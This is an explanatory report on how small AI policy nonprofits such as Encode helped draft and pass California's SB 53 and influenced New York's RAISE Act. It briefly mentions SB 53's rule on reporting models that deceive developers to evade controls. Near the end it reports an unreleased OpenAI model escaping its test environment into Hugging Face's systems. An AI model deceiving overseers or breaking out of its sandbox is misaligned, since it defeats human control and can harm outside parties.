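# How small AI policy nonprofits influence frontier AI regulation

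## What are small AI policy nonprofits, and what do they want from frontier AI law?

Small AI policy nonprofits work on laws about artificial intelligence and have about ten full-time staff or fewer. They draft bills and argue for them, file briefs in court cases, hold coalitions together and check whether companies follow the law. In the United States, a few of them have taken part in most of the major fights over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The best known, Encode, was one of three official sponsors of SB 53, the California law of September 2025 that requires frontier AI companies to disclose how they manage the worst risks. The law's heavier duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A Fortune article published eleven days after the signing, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025),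 reported that Encode had three full-time employees.

The count of three leaves out Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, who was still in college and so not a full-time employee. It also leaves out the other two sponsors and the staff of the senator who carried the bill, who all worked on it too. Encode has grown since, so the definition uses a group's size at the time of the work.

### Encode from 2020 to 2026

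Revanur started the group in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, over an issue unrelated to frontier models. California had passed a law, SB 10, to end cash bail and have courts rely instead on risk assessment tools, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The bail bond industry forced a referendum, and Mic's *These young activists are battling all-knowing tech* describes how Revanur came across the debate and decided that the law would do serious harm of its own. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the measure, according to *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use*, by the privacy group EPIC. Revanur's side won, but it included the bail bond industry, so the result is poor evidence of what a student group a few months old could do.

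The group was then called Encode Justice. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, an unfriendly profile, gives its first concerns as AI in criminal justice and surveillance, and its methods as activism, community organising and education. Much of the group's standing came from its founder, Sneha Revanur. By 2024, Encode Justice's own profile of her, *Sneha Revanur*, listed an appearance at Davos, a White House roundtable on AI with Vice President Harris, and a place on TIME's first list of the 100 most influential voices in AI.

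Encode later took up other harms. It campaigned for two federal bills on AI-generated sexual images: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing them a crime, and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. It also pushed for a provision in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons with humans.

No single date marks Encode's turn to frontier AI. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), a press release from co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, called the signing the end of a multi-year campaign and named Encode among the leaders, so the work must have begun well before that year's bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee still listed the group by its old name, "Encode Justice", as a sponsor of SB 53, while the California Senate Judiciary Committee used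 "Encode".

By July 2026, Encode's team page listed ten people, seven of them in Washington. The two co-executive directors, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, do most of the federal work. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, runs legal strategy and state policy, and Brian McGrail is senior policy counsel. Seve Christian directs California policy from Sacramento. Jesse Rothman manages coalitions from Boston, Ben Snyder supports both state and federal work, Claire Larkin handles strategic operations and partnerships, and Holly Branco runs day-to-day operations. Revanur, the president, is in San Francisco. Even if all ten work full time, Encode still fits the definition, though at its upper limit.

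The newer staff have experience that a student group lacks. McGrail clerked for two federal judges and advised the Deputy Secretary of Commerce. Christian spent seven years in California's legislature and was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, then joined one of the organisations that had sponsored it. Calvin and McGrail had both worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another advocacy group, which suggests that the field draws on a small pool of people.

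### Groups of similar size

Tyler Johnston launched The Midas Project in June 2024 to put public pressure on AI companies. Its first campaign, described in *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024), targeted Cognition, a startup building autonomous coding agents, because it had told the public almost nothing about how it would check them for misuse. The group has since moved towards investigation. In November 2026 it reported that more than 80 right-wing influencers had probably taken money to promote pro-industry articles on X, mostly without disclosing it. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* adds that the marketing firm behind the campaigns appeared to change its link system after Midas contacted it. Johnston is no longer the only staff member. In *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, Woodhouse says he makes the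 group's YouTube videos.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is closer to a small law office. It started in 2024, works remotely and covers dangerous biological research as well as AI. LASST tracks court cases, requests public records and writes amicus briefs, which are arguments given to a court by someone who is not a party to the case. It helped write the brief that Encode filed in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. A group's headcount may therefore leave out people from other groups who worked on what it publishes or files.

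The third SB 53 sponsor, Secure AI Project, was new when the legislature was considering the bill. Its founder, Nick Beckstead, wrote on his personal page, *About Me*, in February 2025 that he had "recently founded" it. He was previously policy lead at the Center for AI Safety and a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. By July, Encode (2025) named the project as a co-sponsor.

| Group | Founded | Staff, with date | Legal form | Main tool |
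|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | July 2020 | 3 full-time (October 2025); 10 listed (July 2026) | | Sponsoring bills, building coalitions |
| The Midas Project | June 2024 (launch) | | 501(c)(3) | Investigations, public campaigns |
| Secure AI Project | By February 2025 | | | Sponsoring bills |
| LASST | 2024 | | 501(c)(3) | Court briefs, records requests |
| *For scale:* Americans for Responsible Innovation | Late 2023 | | 501(c)(4) | Policy advocacy in Washington |
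| *For scale:* AVERI | January 2026 (launch) | 14 planned (January 2026) | | Research and advocacy on outside audits |

Brad Carson, a former congressman, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's revenue rose from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to tax data in Lucido Data's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd*. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

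Some groups do not last. The Center for AI Policy drafted model legislation, endorsed bills and connected policymakers with experts until it ran out of money in 2025. It kept a training network for young advocates and a service that reviews draft bills. The small groups in the table all survived, so their record probably makes small nonprofits look more effective than they are.

### The terms of the laws

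Under SB 53, as PolicyRisk summarizes it, a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The first threshold measures computing, which is only a proxy for danger. In the bill's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

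Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A developer explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces such risks in a document called a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls the framework the law's core requirement and cites risks such as a model helping someone design new biological weapons or attack a power grid. Before the law, such frameworks were largely voluntary.

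An incident report is a notice to the state that something has gone badly wrong. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sets out the main triggers in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025):

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
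- the developer loses control of a model and this kills or injures someone.

The company has 15 days from discovery, or less if people are in imminent danger. An amendment added the requirement of actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As a result, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not meet this definition if nobody was hurt.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The rules on frontier developers that Encode counts among its successes are all state laws, so a single federal statute could undo them all. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*. States can also override local rules, and the amendments to SB 53 stop California's cities and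 counties from regulating frontier models themselves. Encode sponsored that bill while fighting preemption in Congress, so it seems to object more to losing strong state rules without a comparable replacement than to uniform rules in general.

### Tax categories and the lobbying limit

Many US advocacy groups are either 501(c)(3) charities or 501(c)(4) social welfare organisations, named after the clauses of the tax code that exempt them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not take part in election campaigns. A social welfare organisation may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as that is not its primary activity. LASST is a charity. So is The Midas Project, according to a supporter's fundraising page, *Join Kay to support The Midas Project*.

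A US charity can choose to have its lobbying measured by a formula that the IRS, the US tax authority, sets out in *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity that spends $1 million a year on its mission may spend 20% of the first $500,000 on lobbying ($100,000) and 15% of the second $500,000 ($75,000), for a total limit of $175,000. If it spends $200,000 on lobbying, it owes a 25% tax on the extra $25,000, or $6,250.

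Within the overall limit, a lower one applies to grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to press legislators. For the same charity, it is $43,750, according to a table by the Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights. A charity that exceeds either limit once owes money but keeps its tax exemption. The IRS revokes the exemption only if the charity's lobbying spending averages more than 150% of a limit over four years, which here would mean more than $262,500 a year in total or $65,625 on grassroots appeals.

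LASST's *Lawyer* (2026), a job notice, offered between $150,000 and $180,000 a year for someone with at least three years' experience. A $1 million charity, which may spend $175,000 on lobbying, could therefore afford about one such person lobbying full time. The limit hardly matters for LASST, since it applies to attempts to influence legislation and most of LASST's work is in the courts. It matters much more for a group that sponsors bills. The IRS definition of legislation includes specific proposals that a group supports as well as bills already before a legislature, so a sponsor's lobbying counts toward the limit even before the bill is introduced. The formula lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying. One that spends $500,000 may use a fifth of it this way, while one that spends $17 million may use less than 6%.

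Unlike a charity, a 501(c)(4) can make lobbying its only activity, according to the IRS. However, a charity that has lost its exemption by lobbying too much cannot then become a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) also does not have to disclose its individual donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, for using this legal form to pass at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to election committees. Build American AI, which sides with the industry, is also a 501(c)(4).

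### What the groups ask for

The groups share a programme of published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits. Encode called SB 53's approach "trust-but-verify". The four measures depend on one another. The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that trained it. A published framework puts that company's promises on record, incident reports and protected whistleblowers give the state some chance of learning when a promise fails, and outside auditors can check for problems before anything has failed.

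The version of SB 53 before the California Senate Judiciary Committee protected whistleblowers who disclosed that a developer's activities posed a critical risk, or that the developer had misstated how it managed such risks. It also required developers to tell employees about the protection and set up a channel for anonymous reports. Later amendments removed the protection for contractors.

The state laws meet these requests to different degrees. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, California's law allows 15 days, and Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits of frontier companies' safety practices, according to Encode, which lists all three laws as wins. Audits are the most demanding of the four requests because they bring an outsider into the company. Brundage argues for them on the grounds that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". Publishing a framework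 does not by itself change that, since the company still writes it. He and more than 30 other researchers have proposed four levels of assurance. The Decoder reports that the lowest roughly matches present practice, with some outside testing and restricted access to models. The highest would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty.

Beyond these requests, the groups' agendas differ. The Midas Project began by asking companies for better self-governance, which does not require a law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports whistleblower protection and reporting rules, but it also wants a registry of advanced chips, and hardware that stops the chips from working in unauthorised countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes keeping America's lead and avoiding regulatory capture among its ten principles.

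People involved in AI politics also disagree about what the underlying problem is. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts them into six camps. The safety camp holds that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its developers need binding rules now. The camp Gage calls AI populists thinks the problem is who controls the technology. The "tech right" argues that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and wants a single federal law in place of state ones. Encode's requests on frontier models match the safety camp's, but its allies don't necessarily share that camp's view of the problem. SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for AI. When Economic Security California Action welcomed the law, which it had sponsored with Encode, it mentioned access to computing power first and safety second.

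## How did small groups help write California's SB 53?

A legislator's office has a few staff members who cover many subjects, and most of them are unlikely to know how companies train or test a frontier model. Even an outside group with three employees can save the office a lot of work by bringing a draft, some evidence, a witness and answers to the likely objections.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

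*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that most lobbying consists of this kind of help. Earlier theories treated lobbying either as an exchange, in which groups trade campaign contributions for votes, or as persuasion, in which they supply information that changes a legislator's mind. Neither theory explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with firm supporters, whose votes they don't need to buy or change. The prices also seem too low for an exchange. One study the paper cites found that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. And if access depended on money, legislators would have no reason to see groups that have none, yet they regularly call on such groups to testify.

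In their own theory, an office has limited time, staff and expertise. It divides these between the lobbyist's issue and everything else it cares about, choosing the combination it values most. Lobbying lets the office do more without changing its preferences.

Suppose a legislator's office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends 10 of them on AI. A group gives it research that saves 10 hours of work. If the office splits the saved time the same way, it spends only one more hour on AI. An office that already spends 60 hours on AI would spend six more, so the group gets more time spent on AI by helping the legislator who cares most about it.

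Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant, and they think real lobbying is closer to a matching grant. A draft amendment is of little use until the legislator tells an aide to drop other work, develop the details and look for votes. The group can add more as the office puts in more effort, which may leave less time for other issues.

This theory predicts that lobbyists will help their allies, especially their strongest ones. They should prefer legislators who can get a lot done, such as committee leaders, and seldom approach opponents or the undecided. Lobbying should visibly make allies work harder on the issue but change few other legislators' minds. Groups with no money or voters to offer should still get access, because legislators can use their policy research, knowledge of the legislature and spare labour.

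The 2006 paper offers these as hypotheses for others to test, and it is about Congress. It also accepts that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, though it considers the conditions for this fairly uncommon. A state bill also needs the governor's signature, and extra help for the bill's author does little if the governor disagrees with both the author and the group helping.

California is a good place for groups that work this way because its legislature lets them formally sponsor bills. Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) found that 40% of the bills introduced there between 1993 and 2014, and over 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* gives a success rate of 67% for sponsored bills in the 2013–14 session, against 43% for all bills. Groups presumably choose ideas and authors with good prospects,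 so some of that gap would exist even if sponsors did nothing. But there is other evidence that a legislature's capacity limits the influence of interest groups. Kroeger and two co-authors reported this in a 2024 study that used Proposition 140, the 1990 ballot measure that imposed term limits and cut the legislature's budget.

### What a bill sponsor does

In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside person or group whose idea it is, not a legislator as in most of the United States, and the legislator who carries the bill is called its author. According to the state guide *Navigating the Legislative Process* (2020), the sponsor looks for a legislator who agrees to be the author, the Legislative Counsel (the legislature's lawyers) drafts the idea as a bill, and the author introduces it. No committee may hear the bill until it has been in print for 30 days.

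Most of a sponsor's work begins earlier. LeBov and Micheli (2023) advise lobbyists in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* that a sponsored bill is "truly your responsibility" and that they will in effect join the legislator's staff. The sponsor researches the problem and has to show why a law would work better than a lawsuit or a regulation. It writes a fact sheet and usually a first draft of the bill, then takes them to committee staff, the Department of Finance and the governor's office. Choosing which legislator to ask to author the bill is among the hardest decisions, and sponsors often don't get their first choice.

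Opponents want changes once the bill is public, so a sponsor may start by asking for more than it expects to get, leaving it something to give up. LeBov and Micheli warn that this can attract so much opposition that even large amendments won't save the bill. They also advise sponsors to persuade committee members before the hearing, since most have made up their minds by then. When an Assembly committee heard SB 53 on 11 September 2025, each side had only two witnesses with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Other supporters could give only their name, organisation and position.

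Letters about a bill stay in use longer than testimony. Committee staff consider letters that arrive in time, usually a week or more ahead, and may reflect them in the written analysis of the bill, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. The governor decides on roughly 1,000 bills a year, and the file on each contains the letters for and against it, the Senate floor analysis, and recommendations from the finance department and the relevant agency, according to California Globe's *California Governor’s Role in the Legislative Process*. A small group, like anyone else, can therefore get its argument to the governor at almost no cost.

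Staff in the bill author's office still write background material and talking points, seek support, deal with opponents and lobby other offices, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*. LeBov and Micheli list many of the same tasks for sponsors. Because of this overlap, the public record of a bill shows who sponsored it but rarely who wrote a given clause.

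Large sponsors can pay others to do much of the work on a bill. Shaudi Falamaki Fulp, a former Sacramento lobbyist, told KQED that the most powerful sponsors hire the best lobbyists, lawyers, pollsters and public relations firms. Encode shared the work on SB 53 with two other sponsors.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 53 was a second attempt to regulate frontier AI in California. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode sponsored the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

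According to a later summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures against critical harm before training a model. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and the bill would have banned them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the rules on which models were covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

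If a model did serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could owe a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, that is up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the California Chamber of Commerce all objected to the bill. In 2025, the Chamber's coalition of trade groups told the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee that it still considered a model's size a poor measure of its risk, because small developers can build dangerous models too.

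Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and gave much the same reason. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that it might need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

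Newsom's objection about size can't have been decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models and adds a revenue test. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to prevent harm and would have forbidden some releases. SB 53's penalties were also much smaller, and by then Newsom had a report from experts he had chosen.

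After the veto, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group took public comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report in June. The report endorsed no particular bill, but it called for more openness about safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, stronger whistleblower protection and third-party evaluations. It recommended using training compute, if at all, as a simple first filter, and cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

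The subsidy theory explains well why the groups went back to Wiener, who was as strong an ally as they could have found. It explains Newsom's 2024 veto poorly, because helping Wiener had not won Newsom over. That took a report from outside the legislature, which the sponsors of SB 53 could then use.

### SB 53 from January to September 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy, five months before the working group finished. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source. In the Senate, the bill had two parts, both also in SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and the CalCompute public computing cluster. Hardly anyone objected to these. The bill went through three committees without a vote against it and passed the full Senate 37 to 0 on 28 May.

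On 8 July, weeks after the report came out, Wiener amended SB 53 into a bill on frontier AI. The new version required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety protocols, report on each model they released and tell the state about serious incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes him calling the text "a working draft" and inviting anyone with comments to contact his office.

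The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee took him up on it. On 16 July it voted 10–0 for the bill with a long list of amendments that Wiener had accepted, most of which made the bill stricter. Developers would have to state the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, and whether they could shut it down. They would have 24 hours to alert the authorities to an incident that posed an imminent threat. The committee lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. It compared a developer that checks itself to a student who grades their own exam, and added yearly outside audits, though only from 2030 because few firms could yet carry them out.

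To spare startups, the committee narrowed the bill with an amendment that exempted companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue. It took that figure from a proposal that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had published on 7 July, about two months before the company endorsed the bill.

The largest cuts, made on 5 September, changed the bill so much that it had to go back to the same committee, which passed it 12–1 on 11 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records an Assembly vote of 59–7 and a final Senate vote of 29–8. No senator had voted against the bill in May, when it placed few duties on AI companies.

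In that last week, the bill changed faster than its sponsors updated their letter of support. The floor analysis for the final Senate vote reprints a letter from Secure AI Project and its allies saying that the Attorney General would receive incident reports and could change which companies the law covers. The September amendments had moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and removed the power to change the law's scope. Opponents' stated positions may also have been out of date, since the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update theirs.

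Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it became chapter 138 of that year's laws (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). His office presented it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust and still spur innovation.

The signed law holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves, rather than to a safety standard set in the law. Each framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces risk, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and handles the risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and publish a reason for any major change. With each new frontier model it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and about every three months it must send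 the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A company that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation.

### What changed, and who had asked for it

The table starts in July because earlier versions of SB 53 placed no safety duties on developers beyond the whistleblower rules. The last column covers the changes between July and the signed law.

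| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed | Who had asked for the final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | Same computing threshold, revenue over $500 million | Opponents, not named |
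| Main duty | Prevent critical harm; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety protocol in specific detail | Publish and follow a framework that describes the company's approach | Trade coalition (less detail) |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None | Opponents, not named |
| Who updates the law's scope | New state board | Attorney General | Legislature, on advice from the technology department | Trade coalition (objected to the Attorney General's power) |
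| Protected whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Trade coalition (contractors) |
| Highest penalty | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation | Opponents, not named |

For the cuts marked "not named" in the table, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says only that they were made "to address opposition concerns". The requests of the trade coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce are easier to trace because the committee reprinted its letters. In July the coalition complained that the bill used three overlapping terms for danger, and by September two of them had been merged. It objected that a catastrophe could arise from a whole "course of conduct", and the signed law requires a single incident. The coalition also asked for an exemption for information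 already public, permission to use existing model cards (the documents companies publish with a new model) as transparency reports, and some protection for companies that unintentionally make false statements. It got all three in some form.

The coalition did not win the demands it put first. The law's requirements still depend on company size. Companies get no 60-day period to correct violations before facing penalties, and no extra time to investigate incidents before reporting them. The coalition's position stayed "oppose unless amended" to the end. Other trade groups went further, with the Consumer Technology Association urging Newsom to veto the bill, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

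The record ties more of the law's final wording to a coalition that never supported it than to its three sponsors. This is partly because opponents put their demands in letters about a public text, so anyone can check later whether the text changed. Sponsors do much of their work on drafts before the public sees them. The sponsors of SB 53 may well have written large parts of the July version, but the official analyses don't show it.

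One of the small groups' two visible contributions is the argument that Secure AI Project and its allies made in their letter. They quoted four of the working group's recommendations and identified the part of SB 53 that carries out each one. They also argued that the bill requires little beyond what companies already do voluntarily. Both points answer Newsom's veto message, and the first made SB 53 harder to veto because he would have had to reject his own experts' advice.

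Small groups also helped build a coalition of supporters, although the bill author's staff may have recruited some of its members. The committee's list of supporters grew from 40 names in July to 56 in September, though Encode appears three times on each list under different versions of its name. The additions included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the Future of Life Institute and several children's safety groups, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction. These groups have members and causes that a small AI policy nonprofit lacks, and the labour federation is familiar even to legislators who know nothing about frontier models.

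The sponsors gave up some of what they most wanted and still backed the bill. Outside audits were gone from it by September, even though SB 1047 had included them, the working group had made the case for third-party evaluation, and the privacy committee had written a long defence of audits in July. The maximum fine fell to $1 million, a tenth of its earlier level and at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

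### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

OpenAI appears on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents, but it wrote to Newsom directly in August 2025. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI (2025) argued that California's rules work best when they complement federal and global ones. It asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if the developer has a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, or has signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, signed the letter, which said the European code already contained many of the requirements California was considering, according to PYMNTS.

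OpenAI already worked with CAISI and had committed to the European code, so under its own proposal it would have satisfied California's law from the first day. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Goldman that such a clause could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from key requirements.

The legislature didn't adopt it. The signed law has a much narrower clause, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of parts of SB 53 if the federal standard is at least as strict and is intended to address catastrophic risk. Neither a company's own agreement with an agency nor a European code seems to qualify. The official analyses don't identify who asked for the clause.

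After the signing, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version gave a clearer path to matching California's standards with federal ones. Calvin said he laughed out loud when he saw this. Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post hostile to the company, reprints both statements and a reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who said that OpenAI had never opposed the bill and had only commented on how to fit it to other standards. Lehane's claim may be partly true, since the narrow clause does what he describes and OpenAI had asked for something similar. But the company's main request would have let the largest developers avoid the law's requirements, which is hard to call an improvement. Relations were already bad because OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and Calvin in August, while the bill was still before the legislature.

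OpenAI's position has since changed. In August 2026, according to Goryachev (2026), it asked California to strengthen SB 53 with tougher cybersecurity rules and monitoring of frontier models during training. The month before, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had left its testing environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In its letter of support, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reprinted, the company said that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It noted that it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, as did several competitors, but argued that without a law, companies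 might cut back on such work to compete.

Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill, since it would have to change little and its rivals would be bound to do the same. The endorsement still helped the sponsors, because trade groups were warning of burdens on developers and a frontier developer was now calling those burdens reasonable. A small nonprofit can't supply that kind of evidence itself. The sponsors had also already made most of the concessions needed to win Anthropic's support, since the version it endorsed had no audits and no power to stop a release.

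### From the senator's office to Encode

Seve Christian, the lead legislative staffer on SB 53, joined Encode after the work on the bill was done, so the move can't explain any influence Encode had on it. The move matters more for later bills.

Hall and Deardorff list "political intelligence" among the things lobbyists give legislators, such as who is likely to object, how the votes stand and which procedure to use. Outsiders find this harder to acquire than policy expertise because little of it is written down. Someone who has taken a contested AI bill through the legislature probably knows which objections worried committee staff and which were for show. They also know the staff personally. In September 2025 the legislature rewrote, reheard and passed SB 53 within about a week, and a group without such a person could have missed most of that.

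One hire of this kind changes a lot for a group of Encode's size. A trade association can keep several former staffers and hire more for a particular fight, while Encode has one person based in Sacramento. If Christian left, the group would lose much of its knowledge of the legislature.

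## How did California's law spread to New York and Illinois?

A small group that has helped pass a law in one state can offer the same text to the next. It has much less to draft, the likely objections are already on record, and companies find it hard to call a rule unworkable when they already follow it elsewhere. After Illinois adopted its version, the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), told developers that had prepared for the California and New York laws to expect only modest adjustments and no significant new spending for more than a year.

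An exact copy of SB 53 achieves little, because the law governs how a company behaves everywhere. New Yorkers can already read the safety frameworks that California requires. State privacy laws are different, because people in a state without one can't rely on another state's. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky judged that a New York copy would be largely redundant, except that it would let a second attorney general punish violations. A nonprofit gains most if the familiar text gets a bill moving and the nonprofit then adds to it.

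### New York's RAISE Act

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and got it through the legislature in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill did not begin as a copy of SB 53 and more closely resembled the vetoed SB 1047. According to Lapowsky, it covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, and banned them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to report evidence that the risk of harm had increased, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also covered companies that use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, so that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek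 would not escape it.

In New York, bargaining over a bill often continues after it passes. The governor can offer to sign it if legislative leaders promise a second bill with changes. Governor Kathy Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState (2025). Opponents of the RAISE Act therefore had six months after it passed to focus their lobbying on her.

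The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began running ads against Bores, who was by then a candidate for Congress. News of Hochul's plan to weaken the bill came out shortly afterwards, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources thought the super PAC had scared Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions, and Bores had himself recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign.

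OpenAI's lobbying is better documented. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that the company had been especially successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. In the same article, Encode's Nathan Calvin agreed that OpenAI had influenced the New York law, but said the company had watered it down, mainly by pressing Hochul to bring it close to California's.

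In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Even Tech:NYC, the local industry group, hadn't asked for that much and had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 was meant to set a minimum standard but was becoming the maximum. SB 53's sponsors had given up a lot to pass it, and Hochul was now using their compromise to argue for a weaker bill in New York.

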